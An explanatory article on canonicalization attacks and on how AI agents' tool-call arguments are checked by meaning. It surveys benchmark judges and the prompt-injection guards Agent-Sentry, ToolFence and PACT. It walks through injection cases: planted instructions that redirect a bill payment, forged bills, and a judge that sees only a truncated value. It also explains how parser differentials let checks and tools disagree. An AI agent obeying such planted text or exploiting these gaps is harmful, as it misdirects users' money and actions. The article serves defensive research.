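# Canonicalization attacks and the checking of tool arguments by meaning in AI agents

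## What is a tool call, and what is there to check in its arguments?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other programs, called tools. For example, it can book a table instead of describing how to book one, as a chatbot would. To use a tool, the agent sends a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and supplies values called arguments, such as a date, a file path or an amount of money. Many systems check the arguments before the tool receives them.

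Security engineers have decades of experience with checks of this kind, which have often failed. Web attackers found that they could write a forbidden value in an unusual but valid way, so that it passed a check and the program behind the check still acted on it. This is called a canonicalization attack. It matters for agents because some of their checks now use a language model to judge whether a value is the same as an approved one "up to formatting", instead of comparing the text directly.

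The model in an agent never runs anything itself. According to *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model outputs the name of a tool and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a plain-text format that pairs names with values). Ordinary code then extracts the arguments, performs the operation and returns the result, and the model either makes another call or answers the user. The model receives the tool's schema, which describes what the tool does and which arguments it takes, but not the tool's code. So when an agent writes a date for a calendar tool, it relies on the tool's description and can't see the code that will interpret the date.

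### One call from start to finish

Calendar tools are a common teaching example, and Anthropic's *Tutorial* on building an agent uses one throughout. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a dentist's appointment on 5 March 2026.

The agent picks the calendar tool and checks the schema for the date format. In Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for its calendar, start times follow ISO 8601, the international standard that puts the year first, then the month, then the day. So the agent writes "2026-03-05", followed by a time of day that we can ignore for now. This date is the candidate value, the one the agent proposes to send.

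Before the call goes out, a check compares the candidate value with a reference value. Here the reference is the user's own phrase, "5 March 2026"; in other systems it comes from a policy or some other trusted source. The check determines that both values refer to the same day and allows the call. The calendar tool then parses the characters, splitting them into year 2026, month 3 and day 5, and the appointment appears on the right day.

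The agent writes the value, the check approves it and the tool acts on it, each using its own interpretation. The check is meant to catch cases where the agent misunderstood the user, but no later step catches a disagreement between the check and the tool. If the check reads the value as 5 March and the tool reads it as 3 May, the check approves one appointment and the tool makes another. The security question about any argument check is whether it interprets the value the same way as the tool.

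They can differ without any malice. Cohere's *Calendar Agent with Native Multi Step Tool*, a tutorial from another model developer, defines a calendar tool that takes dates with the month first. The dentist's appointment on 5 March becomes "03/05/26", which most Europeans would read as 3 May. The time of day is even easier to misread. Google's instructions are to give the local time with no trailing "Z", which stands for universal time in ISO 8601, and to add an offset from universal time only if the user stated one. For a user in New York in early March, "10:00:00" and "10:00:00Z" are five hours apart, though a casual reader would take them for the same time. A tool that reads the Z as universal time would book the dentist for five in the morning.

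### Why anyone checks the arguments

Wrong argument values are among the most common errors in agents' tool calls, as *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, which newer ones have since replaced, on 3,000 queries in Chinese, of which 2,500 needed a tool. The models failed on 17% to 21% of those 2,500 because of a wrong or missing argument. Errors about time were the largest group for every model, at 8% to 10% of the queries.

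Those rates depend on how hard the queries are. In a second mix with more easy queries, time errors fell to between 4% and 5%, though they were still the largest group. A language model did the sorting, and three human reviewers who checked 100 of its argument-error verdicts upheld 88 to 93 of them. The percentages are therefore slightly uncertain, but there is little doubt about the trouble with dates.

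A check on form alone misses many such errors. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which applications offer tools to language models, requires the servers that host tools to validate every input, and it lists a date in the wrong format as a typical input error. But "2026-03-06" is in the right format, even though it is the wrong day for the dentist. To catch that error, a check must compare the date with the day the user wanted.

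The other reason to check arguments is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent will read in order to steer what it does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real cases increasingly resemble the social engineering used on people, and that filters meant to separate malicious inputs from regular ones usually miss them. A calendar agent reads outside text as part of its job, and OpenAI lists calendar invites among the places where planted instructions can arrive, along with emails, shared documents and web pages.

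An agent under such influence may call a tool it is authorized to use, but with harmful arguments, such as a different recipient or a larger sum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a contaminated argument spreads through execution rather than content, and that a check before execution can block an unauthorized action. A check that runs after the email is sent or the money is transferred may be too late.

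Developers should rely heavily on such a check if the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right about the alternatives. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argued that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's data as a command, can be properly fixed because a database can keep the two apart, but prompt injection may never be. David C advises putting more effort into safeguards that are not themselves language models and that constrain what the system can do, especially where it calls tools. OpenAI makes a similar point with the example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. A customer with a false story may persuade the agent, but an ordinary program still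 limits how much the agent can refund.

A rule-based check, which ordinary code performs, fits this advice. The code might look the value up in an allowlist (a list of permitted values), match it against a pattern or parse it. A check that relies on a language model fits the advice less well, because the value it judges may contain text that an attacker chose.

### Why exact comparison is not enough

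The simplest rule-based check accepts a candidate value only when it matches the reference value character for character. This check rejects the dentist's appointment because "5 March 2026" and "2026-03-05" are different strings, even though they are the same date. The user then has to approve a correct call by hand. After enough false alarms, people tend to approve calls without looking or switch the check off.

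Dates are only one case. Ma and colleagues sort correct values by the route they take into a call. The agent may copy a value from the conversation, take it from the result of an earlier call, convert it to another format, fall back on a default in the tool's schema, or infer it. In one of their examples a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport, and the correct argument is a nine-digit vehicle number that the user never typed and that sits deep in a list of search results. Exact comparison with the user's words works for a straight copy and for little else. (A more tolerant comparison would not rescue the vehicle number either, since nothing in the user's request resembles it. That check needs a different reference value.)

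A programmer can write code to convert values from one format to another, which works well for dates in a few known styles. It gets laborious once users write "next Thursday", or "Vegas" for Las Vegas, and some conversions require knowledge that isn't in the text. For example, a user may ask about Apple shares when the tool expects the stock-market code "AAPL". Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, conjecture that a language model may manage this conversion for popular companies but fail on less common ones unless it has a lookup tool. If they are right, a model checking the conversion could fail on the same companies.

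Language models can handle far more variety than hand-written rules, so designers use them to compare arguments by meaning. A semantic argument check accepts a value based on its meaning, not only its exact text. If the check asks a language model whether two values, or two whole calls, mean the same thing, that model is an equivalence judge. Xu and colleagues used one for scoring because exact string matching penalizes correct arguments that are written differently. The judge's instructions in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents, give "August 20" and "2026-08-20" as an example of a harmless formatting difference. But those in *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, require the exact date pattern wherever a tool's description specifies one.

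"August 20" doesn't include a year. The two values are equal only if the year is already understood, so the judge has to infer it from the context. In a benchmark, a wrong guess makes the agent's score too low or too high. When the tool is connected to a live calendar or bank account, it acts on the result.

### Canonical forms and the two ways to be wrong

Programmers have long handled different spellings of the same value by converting them to a canonical form, the single agreed way of writing that value. This conversion is called canonicalization. A librarian does it when typing the "Jane Austen" on a book's cover as "Austen, Jane" in a catalogue that files authors surname first. Programmers also speak of normalization, often meaning a partial clean-up, such as removing extra spaces. Once both values are in canonical form, code can compare them exactly. For example, it can turn "5 March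 2026" into "2026-03-05" and compare the result with the agent's value character by character.

Perhaps the most common way to compare identifiers is to convert each one to a canonical form and compare the results, according to *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes* (Thaler, 2013), a paper for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design. This works only if all the parties agree on the same canonical form and use the same procedure to reach it. When two programs read the same input differently, security researchers call the difference a parser differential. Similarly, a clerk in Boston would read "03/05/26" on a paper form as March 5, while a clerk in London would read it as May 3, and each would be correct by local custom.

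Thaler gives a hypothetical case in which such a difference lets someone break into an account. A company buys accounts on a web service for its employees and identifies each account by a web address. The company's software treats anything after a "#" as part of the address, but the service's software ignores it. A dishonest employee registers an account name that matches a colleague's up to the "#" and has extra text after it. The company's software treats this as a new name and issues a pass for it. The service then ignores the extra text and opens the colleague's account, though either program would be fine alone.

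A check that compares two values can make two kinds of error, depending on how the tool treats those values. In a false acceptance, the check judges them to be the same although the tool treats them differently. A hotel clerk makes this error by taking "Schmid" for a misspelling of "Schmidt" and handing over the key to another guest's room. In a false rejection, the check judges them to be different although the tool treats them the same. Airline staff make this error when they turn away a passenger whose ticket reads "Mueller" and whose passport reads "Müller". A judge can be right about ordinary English and still commit a false acceptance if the tool follows different rules. For example, most people would call 10:00 and 10:00Z the same time, but a tool may treat them differently.

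Thaler, who uses the terms false positive and false negative, shows that the harm from each error depends on what a match is for. Where a match grants permission, a false acceptance lets through something the check should have stopped, and a false rejection blocks legitimate work. On a blocklist, where a match means refusal, the effects are reversed, and the danger is that the check fails to recognize a forbidden value. Designers can usually tune a comparison to make fewer errors of one kind if they accept more of the other, and engineers almost always consider wrongly granting permission far worse than wrongly blocking a request.

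A check that accepts a value as "the same up to formatting" grants permission on a match, so false acceptance is its dangerous error. Designers adopt such a check to avoid false rejections, but greater tolerance tends to increase false acceptances unless the judge is also very good at telling apart values that look alike. Thaler separates identifiers that have one well-defined method of comparison from those that have none, such as human names. A user's phrase is usually of the second kind, while a tool parses its argument by fixed rules. This also makes the equivalence judge's task harder, because it has to match one with the other, often without having seen the code that applies those rules.

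On the web, attackers exploited differences between how a check interpreted an input and how the program behind it did. The question for agents is whether checks that accept arguments based on their meaning reintroduce such differences.

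## Who compares arguments by meaning, and against what?

Language models compare arguments by meaning in two settings. In a benchmark, a model grades an agent's calls by checking whether their values mean the same as those in the correct answers. In a live system, the comparison is part of a guard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and decides whether each call runs. Three guards from 2026, Agent-Sentry, ToolFence and PACT, mostly check where a value came from or whether the user would have wanted it, rather than whether two values mean the same.

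### Judges that score benchmarks

The judge in PluginEval, the Chinese benchmark that revealed so many date errors, is a fixed language model (GPT-5.2). Xu and colleagues call it "gold-anchored", where "gold" is the field's term for an answer that people have verified. The judge receives the agent's calls, the gold calls and the user's query. It first matches tools by exact name, so a call to the wrong tool never reaches the argument comparison. It then sets aside pairs in which one side has no arguments. For each remaining pair, it decides whether the arguments mean the same thing given the query, and returns a yes or no with a short reason.

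The judge accepts aliases, "formatting variations", equivalent numbers or data types, and lists that keep the requested constraint. It is stricter about time, and does not treat a range with different start and end dates as equal to a single gold date. The judge may use the query to interpret the gold answer but not to add requirements, and it fails a call that merely looks plausible. If the gold value for the dentist's appointment were "2026-03-05", the judge should pass "5 March 2026" even if the calendar tool couldn't parse it, because the judge's inputs don't include the tool's schema.

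If the judge breaks down, the software retries up to five times and then counts the query as a failure, so the model under test loses a point.

Greenstein and colleagues used a judge for a different purpose. They had generated training data for tool-using models and wanted to know whether a small open model did better when trained on it than on either of two older datasets. On most of the tests, Amazon's Nova Pro compared each response with the correct answer and marked it right or wrong. For the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, they used the benchmark's own code, which parses each call into its parts and checks them by rule. The model trained on the new data scored higher by about 4 percentage points under the model judge and by 7 to 8 under the code. The margins needn't match because the tests were different, but both methods ranked the same model first. Occasional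 wrong verdicts matter little in such a comparison if the judge errs about equally often for each model.

### A guard that asks a model last

All three guards defend against prompt injection, and their developers tested them on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, travel, Slack and office tools in which some of the data contains planted instructions. A useful guard has to stop the attacks and still let the agent do its job. The teams measure attacks stopped and tasks completed in different ways, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which guard is better.

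Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a certain file, and an attacker wants the agent to use a different account number. The request doesn't include the account number, so the agent has to copy it from somewhere else, and comparing the call with the user's words can't confirm it.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that learns what normal calls look like from records of earlier runs. The guard adds fields to each tool's schema in which the agent must report each value's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. It removes these fields before the tool runs. An agent under attack may report wrongly, so the guard also searches earlier tool results for each value.

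The first layer checks for patterns without interpreting the text. In one version, a statistical classifier estimates the probability that a call is malicious from 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources. The guard allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher, and otherwise sends it to the second layer. A simpler version uses rules that combine eleven hand-written detectors, and it allows the call if no rule applies.

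The second layer is an allowlist of values that the same tool received for the same argument in earlier harmless runs. Known values from trusted sources pass. The list covers slowly changing values, such as recipients and account numbers, but not amounts, so this layer can pass a payment of any size to a known recipient.

Allowlists have another weakness that better comparison of values would not fix. In one of the simulated offices, the same email address, belonging to a contact named Lily, is correct when the user asks the agent to write to her and wrong when the instruction comes from planted text. Progent, an older guard that relies on hand-written policies, must either list Lily and let the attack through or leave her out and break the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the two cases because in the attack her address came from a tool's output and the user never asked for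 an email.

Calls that neither layer can settle go to the third layer, a language model that acts as a judge. The electricity bill payment is likely to reach it, because the account number is new and comes from a file that outsiders may have written. The judge receives the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and an excerpt from each untrusted source. Its prompt says to treat the excerpts as data, never as instructions. The judge must decide whether the payment serves the user's goal and whether the account number appeared in ordinary descriptive text, such as the bill's payment details, or in a passage containing instructions, such as "use this account instead". It can only allow or block the call, and the prompt has no rule for cases where it is unsure.

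The judge never has to decide whether two values are equal, but it can still be wrong about a value. Sequeira and colleagues concede that a forged bill with the attacker's number in the usual place would probably get through. The guard also shows the judge at most 120 characters of each value, while the tool receives all of it, which is a small mismatch of the kind that caused problems on the web.

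To test the guard, they replayed 5,380 recorded runs from seven simulated agents, including 2,081 in which an attack had succeeded. On tasks held out from training, the version with the statistical classifier blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs, and the judge decided only 3.1% of the actions. The original tasks of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, were harder, partly because their requests leave more to the files the agent reads. On these, the same version blocked 91.2% of attacks and allowed 69.1% of harmless runs, while the simpler version blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%. The abstract's figures of 94.3% and 95.1% come from fitting and testing the guard on the same runs. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a block, so the share of harmless runs allowed is not quite the share of tasks the agent would have completed.

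They also tested the judge alone. With a carefully tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of the harmless runs in the larger set and blocked 95.4% of the attacks, close to the full guard's results. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of the harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of the attacks. This drop supports Sequeira and colleagues' description of a judge as "brittle" when it is the sole defence.

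### A guard that fixes the rules before the agent starts

A guard could avoid all this by asking the user about every call, but users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of the auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) cites that account as a reason to automate the decision.

ToolFence makes most of its decisions before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. A language model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and turns them into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and sets one of three rules for every argument:

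- A fixed value must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived value must appear in the output of a named source.
- A free value is up to the agent, because it carries no authority.

From then on, ordinary code checks each call. For the electricity bill, the list would permit one payment to an account number that appears in the bill file. The code would reject a payment to a number from a stray email, and it would also reject a second payment. If the attacker can write to the bill file, the planted number will appear there too, and this rule alone may not distinguish it from the real one.

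The code refuses a call when its check is inconclusive. If the agent needs a permission that the list lacks, a second language model, instructed to deny when unsure, can grant it. This model sees what kind of source each argument must have, but the description of the arguments omits their values. The agent then proposes the call again, and the code checks the values.

Read literally, the rule for fixed values requires an exact match, so the dentist's appointment would fail unless the permission already had the date in the tool's format.

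For comparison, Li and colleagues also tested a per-call judge, a language model that rules on every call. It receives the request, the tool's description, the arguments and a label that code assigns to each argument. The label is "user" if the value occurs word for word in the request, "tool" with the tool's name if the agent copied the value from a result, and "model" if it occurs in neither. The judge can also receive up to 400 characters of the source text. It must deny an action that changes something if it is unsure about that action. A "model" label on a recipient, amount or date is also a reason to deny, unless the request "clearly fixes that value another way".

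That exception raises the equivalence question again. The string "2026-03-05" does not appear in a request for 5 March 2026, so the code labels it "model". The judge then has to decide whether the user's phrase determines the date. PluginEval's judge makes the same decision about a gold answer, but here a yes leads to the appointment being booked.

The per-call judge did fairly well. Li and colleagues ran 800 cases from Agent Security Bench, another simulated test, with Llama 3.3-70B as the agent:

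| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Per-call judge | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| ToolFence without its argument rules | 24.0% | 45.0% |

Attacks succeeded only slightly more often against the judge than against the full system, but the judge took twice as long to run. In the last row, ToolFence had no rules for arguments. It still controlled which tools the agent could use, but nearly a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

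On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent's model, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to zero, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Attacks that spread their instructions over many records were much harder to stop. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% still succeeded with the same model.

A smaller experiment shows that exact matching can't catch an attack when the reference value is itself wrong. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's permission rules on 285 unauthorized calls, and the rules let five through. All five came from one task in which the user's own request already contained the attacker's account number, described as belonging to a "new landlord", so the value in the call matched the reference exactly.

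### A guard that looks at where a value came from

PACT starts from the observation that the same outside text can be harmless in one argument and dangerous in another. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of a web page sent to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A guard that gives one verdict on all outside influence in a call has to let the page influence both arguments or neither.

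PACT therefore attaches a contract to each argument. The contract states the argument's role, such as target, command or content, and the lowest level of trust it accepts. There are four levels. Constants from trusted software rank highest, followed by the user's own words, then tool output, then external material such as web pages. When the agent combines values, the result takes the lowest trust level among them:

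τ(combined) = min(τ₁, τ₂)

An argument passes only if its value's trust level, τ, is at least the contract's minimum and none of its sources is on a forbidden list. For an email, the recipient must have the user's trust level or higher, but the body may be external. Summarizing a web page doesn't make its content trusted, because the summary keeps the page's low trust level and the record of its origin.

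Code makes this check without comparing any value with a reference. PACT does compare values beforehand, to find out where each one came from. It looks for an exact match with the user's input or a trusted constant, then with a field in an earlier tool result. If neither matches, it uses hand-written heuristics to recognize the value as a transformed version of a known source. If the origin is still unclear, PACT assumes low trust for an argument that carries authority. For other arguments, it asks a language model and assumes low trust if the model isn't confident.

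PACT needs those heuristics to handle the dentist's date. The string "2026-03-05" matches nothing the user typed, so PACT must recognize it as "5 March 2026" in another format before giving it the user's level of trust. If PACT made such a link wrongly, it would trust an outsider's value as much as the user's own. On 20 real tools, the automatic system identified sources correctly 77.4% of the time and roles 87.1% of the time.

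When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct sources themselves, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. They then ran the automatic version live on AgentDojo, with 97 harmless tasks, 27 attack tasks and five models as agents. On the three models they describe as strongest, no attack succeeded. The agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the harmless tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a guard. CaMeL, an earlier guard that keeps planning separate from untrusted text, also stopped every attack but left the agents with about 30%. (For the other two models, the text gives PACT's security as 96.3% and the results table as 100%, a difference of one attack.)

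Two of the three strongest models resisted 26 of the 27 attacks without a guard, so PACT's perfect security score was an improvement of only one attack on each. The stronger evidence for PACT is that it preserved more useful work than CaMeL.

The rules themselves probably cause some of the lost work. By default, PACT treats a retrieved file as external and an account number as a target, and a target needs the user's level of trust. It would therefore block the electricity payment unless a trusted procedure certified the number. Sequeira and colleagues describe requests to pay a bill from a file as typical of AgentDojo.

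### Sorting the checks

The table groups these checks by what they compare the candidate value with. A guard can appear more than once because its parts may compare the value with different things.

| Candidate compared with | Check | Who compares | In doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value | Scoring judge of Xu and colleagues | Model | Counts the query as failed if the judge breaks down |
| Reference value | Scoring judge of Greenstein and colleagues | Model | Must still mark right or wrong |
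| Reference value | Agent-Sentry, layer 2 (also looks at the source) | Code | Passes the call to layer 3 |
| Reference value | ToolFence, fixed values | Code | Blocks |
| Source | Agent-Sentry, layer 1 | Code | Passes the call to layer 2 |
| Source | ToolFence, derived values | Code | Blocks |
| Source | PACT | Code, with a model for some unclear sources | Assumes low trust |
| User's intent | Agent-Sentry, layer 3 (also looks at the source) | Model | Must still allow or block |
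| User's intent | ToolFence, review of new permissions | Model | Denies |
| User's intent | Per-call judge tested with ToolFence | Model | Denies actions that change something |

The benchmarks use a model to compare the candidate argument with a reference value. The guards make this comparison in code and use models mainly to assess intent, which is hard to write rules for.

### Why the same mistake costs more in a guard

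PluginEval gives a rough idea of how often a good judge accepts a wrong result. Three people each reviewed 100 results the judge had marked as correct and disagreed with one to five of them. If five in 100 were wrong, the best model's score of 67.6% would be three or four points too high. This would hardly mislead readers of the benchmark, because the other models' scores would probably rise too.

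When a guard makes one of those errors, it lets through a call that it should have blocked. That call could transfer money to the wrong account, and the 95 correct verdicts would not recover it.

The error rate is also less informative when someone is trying to cause errors. PluginEval's reviewers looked at ordinary mistakes that models made while answering queries, whereas an attacker can keep looking for a value that the judge accepts but the tool reads differently. If the judge always accepts that value, the attack will always work, however well the judge scores on average.

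A guard also has less to go on. PluginEval's judge compares each call with a complete answer that people have checked. A guard usually has only the user's phrase, which may be vague, or a value from a file, which may be forged. (If it had a complete and correct call on hand, it could send that one and ignore the agent's version.)

### Where "the same up to formatting" comes in

PluginEval's allowance for "formatting variations" is very close to the rule in question, but it applies to test answers. None of the three guards has a model check directly whether a candidate value equals an approved one apart from formatting. The per-call judge tested with ToolFence comes closest, since it may accept a value that the request specifies in different words. Its test results cover whole attacks and tasks, so they don't show how often it gets that judgement right.

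Code can allow for formatting differences too. PACT's heuristics accept some transformed values, and Agent-Sentry ignores capitalization when it searches a text for a value. That is harmless for a bank account number, but some systems treat "Report" and "report" as different files. A programmer can read such a rule and test it against the tool, but a model told to ignore formatting has to judge on each call which differences the tool would also ignore.

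## When is it safe to treat two values as the same?

A difference in how two values are written is harmless if the tool does the same thing with both. Let T(v) stand for what the tool does with a value v, such as the appointment it creates, the file it opens or the sum it transfers. A check that accepts a candidate value c because it matches a reference value r is safe if

c judged the same as r ⇒ T(c) = T(r)

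The arrow means "implies". If the check accepts a value, the tool must treat that value exactly like the reference. The converse need not hold, so the check may reject some values that the tool would have treated the same way.

Larry Masinter, a co-author of the internet standard for web addresses, described the same idea in a 2014 comment on a newer standard. Every program that processes web addresses implicitly has its own definition of equality, in which two addresses are equal if the program gives the same result for both. Masinter added that comparison is generally "predictive". A check on an agent is predictive too, because it runs before the tool and has to predict what the tool will do.

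The reference value may be something the tool can't read. A calendar tool that takes only ISO dates, for example, would probably return an error for "5 March 2026". T(r) then has to mean the action the user's phrase calls for, which here is an appointment on that day.

If the reference is already in the tool's format, exact comparison meets the condition, because the same characters normally lead to the same action. A check that rejects everything also meets it, so safety can't be the only goal. John D. Cook's *Decimal Separator and Internationalization* (2025) describes software that came close to this at the start of a course. Its input validation refused numbers in French notation, with a decimal comma, and its parsing code refused the American decimal point. This kept out wrong numbers but also every correct number with a decimal part, so the attendees had to switch their computers to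 US settings.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay €1.50 for parking, and the agent sends "1.500" to a payment tool that follows German number conventions. A judge that treats the extra zero as harmless would accept the value. The tool parses it as fifteen hundred and transfers €1,498.50 too much.

A false rejection is much cheaper. The user sees a prompt and confirms a payment that was correct all along. If that takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth €36 an hour, each false rejection costs 10 cents, so the one false acceptance costs as much as about 15,000 of them. (This leaves out the risk that people stop reading the prompts.)

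On a blocklist, the condition turns around. For a forbidden value b, the check is safe if

T(c) = T(b) ⇒ c judged the same as b

A check against a blocklist must match every value that the tool would treat as the same as a blocked one, and it may match more. For example, a list of people whom the agent must not email should probably ignore capitalization, even if a few mail systems don't, because an unnecessary match only blocks a message.

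A comparison used for both allowlists and blocklists must treat two values as the same exactly when the tool does. Thaler therefore advises systems that both allow and deny to avoid identifiers with no single well-defined method of comparison. Web and email addresses are also awkward on blocklists because their standards favour comparisons suited to granting permission on a match.

The same choice comes up outside security, for example in a web cache, which keeps copies of pages and must discard a copy when the original changes. If the cache wrongly matches two addresses (a false positive), it discards a good copy and fetches it again, but if it misses a match (a false negative), it keeps serving an outdated page. Masinter, in *Internationalized Resource Identifiers*, gives this as a case where false negatives do more harm.

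### Four pairs of values

In each of these pairs, a reasonable person could call the difference one of formatting. Whether that person is right depends on the tool.

| Reference and candidate | The same for | Different for |
|---|---|---|
| "3 April 2026" and "03/04/2026" | A tool that reads the day first | A tool that reads the month first and acts on 4 March |
| "1500" and "1.500" | A tool with German number settings | A tool with US settings, which reads the candidate as 1.5 |
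| "Report.txt" and "report.txt" | A Windows folder with standard settings | A Linux folder, which can hold both files |
| "smith@example.com" and "Smith@example.com" | A mail host that ignores capital letters | A mail host where these are two people |

Dates are more ambiguous when the year has only two digits. *Date formats*, from the web standards consortium W3C, gives the example of a Japanese speaker reading 03/04/02 on an English page from a German site. The date could mean 4 March 2002, 3 April 2002 or, with the year first, 2 April 2003.

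Exact comparison doesn't help if the reference is ambiguous. A British user may type "03/04/2026" to mean 3 April. If the agent copies the date character for character, the strings match, but a tool that reads the month first will book 4 March.

For numbers, a small change to the reference can reverse the answer. In the Unicode Consortium's German formats, "1.500" is fifteen hundred and "1,5" is one and a half. If the reference in the table were "1.5" instead of "1500", only the US tool would treat the pair as the same. There are also more than two conventions. Microsoft's *Locale-sensitive number grouping* shows the same number written as 1,234,567.89 in the United States, 1’234’567.89 in Switzerland and 12,34,567.89 in India. According to Oracle's *International Language Environments Guide*, systems frequently misread data files from places with other conventions.

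Whether two file names that differ only by case refer to the same file can depend on the folder as well as the operating system. Windows normally ignores case in file names, but Microsoft's *Adjust case sensitivity* explains that an administrator can change the setting for a single folder, so two folders on one disk may follow different rules. It also says that when Windows programs can't distinguish two files whose names differ only by case, the file browser shows both but opens the same one whichever the user selects. A person who approved the right file could therefore still get the other.

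Email addresses are harder still, because even the tool that sends the message can't determine whether two spellings reach the same mailbox. The mail standard, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), allows only the host named after the "@" to interpret the part before it. Some hosts treat "smith" and "Smith" as different users, so other software must preserve the capitals. The domain after the "@" is never case-sensitive.

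Klensin also discourages hosts from relying on this distinction. The documentation of a sign-in library, django-allauth's *Email*, goes further and calls case-sensitive addresses a bad idea that later standards moved away from. But a draft successor to the mail standard, IETF's *SMTP* (2025), keeps the rule. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops internet standards.) Ignoring case is probably right for most addresses, but a check that grants permission can't assume that case doesn't matter. Thaler notes that, for this reason, some security mechanisms require the part before the "@" to match exactly.

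Whether a rule such as "ignore capital letters" is right depends on the tool. A judge that receives only two strings has to guess, however capable it is, because the strings don't show how the tool will treat them. The tool's schema helps if it gives the date format, but it is unlikely to specify how a stranger's mail host treats capitals in an address.

Identical values can also refer to different things at different times. In one of Thaler's examples, a company gives bob@example.com to an employee named Bob and, after he leaves, to another Bob. An approval given for the first Bob's address then covers the second. The meaning of other names depends on where a program uses them. For example, "localhost" refers to whichever computer the program is running on.

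Looking up what two values refer to is an unreliable way to decide whether they are the same. Thaler describes systems that treat two hostnames as equal if they lead to the same IP address. But unrelated sites can share an address, and one site can have several, with the result depending on the requester's location or the load on the server. The lookup may also reveal to outsiders which names the system is checking, and the result may change between the check and the tool's action.

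### Why "close enough" does not carry over

The relation "the tool does the same thing with both" is what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. It has three properties:

- Every value is equivalent to itself.
- If a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a.
- If a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c.

The last property, transitivity, follows from the definition. If T(a) = T(b) and T(b) = T(c), then T(a) = T(c). This equivalence relation sorts all values into separate groups, one for each thing the tool might do.

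Similarity isn't transitive, because small differences add up. A meeting at 10:00 is close enough to one at 10:05, and 10:05 is close enough to 10:10, but nobody would treat a meeting at 10:00 as the same as one at noon.

Formatting differences can also add up, sometimes in just two steps. A lenient judge might treat "1.5" and "1.500" as the same because trailing zeros don't change a decimal, and "1.500" and "1500" as the same because many countries use a point to separate thousands. Together, these decisions equate 1.5 with 1500, a pair the judge would surely reject if it compared them directly.

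Accepting "1.5" as the same as "1.500", and "1.500" as the same as "1500", can't be safe in both cases. The tool would have to treat "1.5" and "1500" alike, which no working payment tool does. More generally, if a chain of accepted pairs connects two values that the tool treats differently, at least one of those pairs was falsely accepted. This follows from the safety condition whatever the tool's rules are, so someone can detect the error from the chain without knowing which convention the tool uses.

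The converse doesn't hold. A safe check can treat a and b as the same, and b and c as the same, but still treat a and c as different, because it may be stricter than the tool.

Chains matter most when a system reuses its own decisions. If a guard adds every value it accepts to its list of approved values, each new value only has to resemble the last one, and after enough calls the list could contain values the user would never have approved. A guard that always compares with the original reference avoids this drift, though it can still be wrong about a single pair.

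Comparison by canonical form avoids chains. If K(v) is the canonical form of v, the check accepts a and b when K(a) = K(b), and this relation is always transitive. But it may be the wrong equivalence relation for the tool. Code that converts file names to lower case before comparing them treats "Report.txt" and "report.txt" as the same file, but on Linux they are different files. For safety, K must never give the same result for two values that the tool distinguishes.

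### One object, one code

The next step is to ask what a format would need for this problem not to arise. Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, answers with a "uniqueness condition", which requires each object to have exactly one valid code. The object is the thing meant, such as a number or a signature, and the code is the sequence of bytes that represents it. An encoder, enc, writes objects as codes, and a decoder, dec, reads codes as objects. For every object x, the condition is

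dec⁻¹({x}) = {enc(x)}

The left side is the set of all codes the decoder reads as x. The condition requires that set to contain only the code the encoder writes for x.

Even if an encoder always writes a value the same way, the value may have more than one valid code. For example, an encoder may always write one half as "1/2", but if the decoder also accepts "2/4", one half has two valid codes. Many formats have this problem because programmers tend to write decoders that accept more than their encoders produce.

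When the condition holds, exact comparison makes neither kind of error, because two valid codes are identical if and only if they stand for the same object. Comparing values then doesn't require a judge, at least when they are already in the format.

Brömme shows that the condition can fail in two ways.

**One object can have several codes.** For example, Bitcoin and Ethereum use ECDSA, a digital signature method, to prove that the owner of a secret key approved a transaction. A signature is a pair of numbers, (r, s). If (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a large fixed number that is part of the method. Anyone who sees a signature can therefore write a second valid version of it without knowing the key.

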